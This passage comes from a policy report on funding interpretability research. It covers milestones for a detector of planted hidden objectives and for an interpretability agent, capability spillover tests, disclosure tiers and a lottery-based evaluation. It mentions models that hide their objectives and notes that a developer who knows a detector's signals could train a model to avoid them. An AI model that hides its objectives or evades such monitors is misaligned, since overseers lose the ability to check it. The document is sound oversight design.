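The testing team should instead build small models containing mechanisms that the team understands and hasn't published. The agent will also produce explanations that can't be compared with a known answer. For these, *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that experts check a random sample, such as 5 percent, without knowing which ones automated checks have flagged. If the agent wrote 2,000 explanations and the experts found 10 mistakes in a sample of 100, the true error rate would probably be between 6 and 17 percent.

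The two grants could then have these conditions:

| | Detector | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety milestone after one year | Finds 50% of planted objectives and wrongly flags at most 10% of clean models | Correctly explains 60% of planted mechanisms |
| Safety milestone after two years | Finds 70%, wrongly flags at most 5%, and beats methods that don't look inside the model by 10 percentage points | Correctly explains 80%, and beats a language model that can't choose its own experiments |
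| Capability report | Train two identical small models, using the detector's signals in only one, and compare their scores and costs | Ask the agent, and the general-purpose agent it is based on, to make a small model cheaper to train |
| Capability change that triggers a review | More than 10% lower cost for the same performance | Saves at least 10 percentage points more than the general-purpose agent |

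The agent's capability report provides the comparison that the fixed-capability rule lacked. If the general-purpose agent cuts training costs by 8 percent and the team's version cuts them by 9 percent, the team has added little that capability researchers could use. A 25 percent cut from the team's version would mean the project has a large capability spillover, regardless of its interpretability results.

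A funder should ask for a project's safety and capability gains separately, not just the safety-capabilities ratio that Hendrycks and Mazeika write of improving. A project that raises safety by 20 points and capabilities by 10 has a ratio of 2, while one that raises safety by 2 points and capabilities by 0.5 has a ratio of 4. The second has the higher ratio, although it has achieved very little. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the capability change is close to zero, which is what the funder hopes for.

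Teams will be tempted to game these measures by tuning a detector to the kinds of objectives in a public benchmark, or by choosing capability tests on which their method happens to show no change. The program's testing team should therefore run the final tests itself, on objectives that the researchers haven't seen. A Schmidt Sciences competition uses a similar design, in which one group has to find deceptive behavior without knowing what it is. Hidden tests only partly solve the problem, because the testers may also fail to imagine the objectives that real models develop.

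### What should end the funding

The midterm review takes place after one year, when the first milestones are due. The funder could end the detector grant if the detector does no better than methods that don't use the model's internals and the team can't explain why it should improve. Missing the 50 percent target wouldn't be enough on its own, since many ARPA-E projects missed milestones and recovered.

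A large capability gain should first lead to a pause. The reviewers would ask whether the team can get the safety benefit without the part that makes models cheaper. If it can, the team drops that part and continues. If it can't, and the expected safety benefit doesn't clearly outweigh the gain, the grant ends. The 10 percent threshold is a judgment call, and a funder more worried about capabilities could set it lower, as long as its tests are precise enough to distinguish a small gain from chance.

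Researchers who expect to lose their grant for reporting a capability gain will avoid looking for one. The funder could deal with this by guaranteeing that a team that reports a gain promptly will keep its salaries until the end of the two years and use them to work on another project within scope. A team that hides a gain would lose the money and be ineligible for later rounds.

Software could help find unreported capability gains. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt to advanced AI development. One uses AI systems to screen researchers' code for prohibited work, and another tests models for unexplained improvements. A grant program needs much less checking than a halt does, but it could use lighter versions of both methods and have a person examine anything they flag. Scher warns that badly designed checks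 could harm legitimate research, and that measured performance can only show where to investigate further.

Tests on small models would catch some spillovers and miss others. Scher cites a study which found that researchers used less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide to develop about half the techniques in two well-known language models. A public testing team could afford that much hardware, but because effects can change with scale, finding no change in a small model is only weak evidence that there would be none in a larger one.

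### Open, delayed and restricted release

Before publishing, each team would send its paper and code to a small panel, which would choose one of three kinds of release. Most results should be open immediately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that the dual-use nature of interpretability is no reason to restrict the research itself, so the panel should have to give a specific reason for delaying or limiting a release.

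Delayed release suits results that expose a fixable weakness. If the detector team discovers a type of objective that every known detector misses, it could tell the affected developers and publish six months later, giving them time to respond. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends working with developers before releasing detailed analyses of how their models fail.

Sharing a capability spillover with developers first would be a mistake, since they are best able to use it. The panel would have to keep the result from them during the delay, and the delay helps only in some cases. Suppose a result cuts costs by 10 percent and companies would have found it in eight months. Publishing now scores 80 on the g × m measure, and waiting six months reduces this to 20. If companies would have needed five years, waiting six months only reduces the score from 600 to 540.

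Restricted release is for results that would still be harmful after a delay. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes one version, in which trusted institutions use a sensitive system through a monitored online service that checks their identity and records what they do. The agent team could publish its findings about models openly and offer the agent only through such a service. If the agent can modify itself, the funder could also require a named person to authorize its release and record the decision, following a rule in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026).

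The team may also need to restrict access to parts of the detector. A developer who knows which internal signals it reads could train a model, on purpose or by accident, that avoids them. The team could publish the method and its error rates but keep some test models and signals for independent auditors.

The panel will often be unsure which kind of release is safest. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no public benchmark yet measures whether autonomous research systems help attackers or defenders more. The survey also cites an earlier warning against copying the disclosure rules for software flaws, because the balance between attack and defense differs between fields. A developer can often fix a software flaw with an update, but may not know how to fix a model that hides its objectives.

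Review also delays publication in a field where a few months can make a paper obsolete. Suppose the 16 teams produce 100 papers. If the panel clears 90 of them in two days and another eight in ten days, and holds two back for six months, the average delay is about six days, with more than half of it due to the two papers held back. To keep the panel from becoming slow, the funder could let teams publish if they hear nothing within ten working days. An overworked panel will then occasionally let through a paper it should have held back, but delaying all the program's safety results would also do harm.

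Restricted release could leave results with the largest companies. They have the most powerful models, the security staff to meet strict conditions and the closest contact with the reviewers. University researchers who can't use the agent would fall behind, and outsiders couldn't check its results. The funder can reduce this problem by giving no company exclusive or earlier access, reserving places for universities and small developers, and paying for their computing. Restrictions could also expire after a year unless the panel renews them. Some imbalance would remain because a large company can do more with the same access, which is a good reason to use this option rarely.

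### Learning the program's own spillover rate

To estimate what its teams would have done without the money, the program could award some of its grants by lot. Reviewers would choose the six best proposals outright and draw lots for the other ten grants among 20 proposals they consider about equally good. The follow-up study would spend five years tracking the ten teams that win the draw and the ten near misses that lose it.

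The results might look like this:

| | 10 winners | 10 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that carried out the proposed project | 10 | 4 |
| Teams whose proposed project raised capabilities | 3 | 1 |
| Teams whose other work raised capabilities instead | 1 | 4 |
| All teams that raised capabilities | 4 | 5 |

Three of the ten funded projects raised capabilities, a gross spillover rate of 30 percent. Among the applicants who narrowly missed funding, one project did so without a grant, so the program's money accounts for about two of the three. But most of these near misses couldn't afford their interpretability projects, and as a group they did more capability work elsewhere than the winners did. Overall, slightly fewer winners than near misses raised capabilities, so the program might even have slowed capabilities progress.

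The comparison is fair only if the funder examines both groups equally closely. Winners have to report capability changes, but applicants who narrowly missed funding don't, so winners would seem to cause more spillovers even if there were no difference. The program's testers should therefore ignore the winners' private reports for this comparison and run the same tests on both groups' published work. Whoever classifies the results shouldn't know which teams won.

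Teams whose proposals were narrowly rejected have little reason to cooperate with the funder. Paying each team $5,000 a year to complete a short survey would cost $250,000 over five years, a quarter of the follow-up budget. The survey should include a question about whether anyone else funded the proposed project.

Ten teams in each group are far too few to measure a typical spillover rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20 and 30 percent, a study would need about 290 winners and 290 near misses, or 29 programs of this size. The final report should therefore list every project with both of its measures, give the number of papers in each release category, and use definitions that let other governments add their own results.
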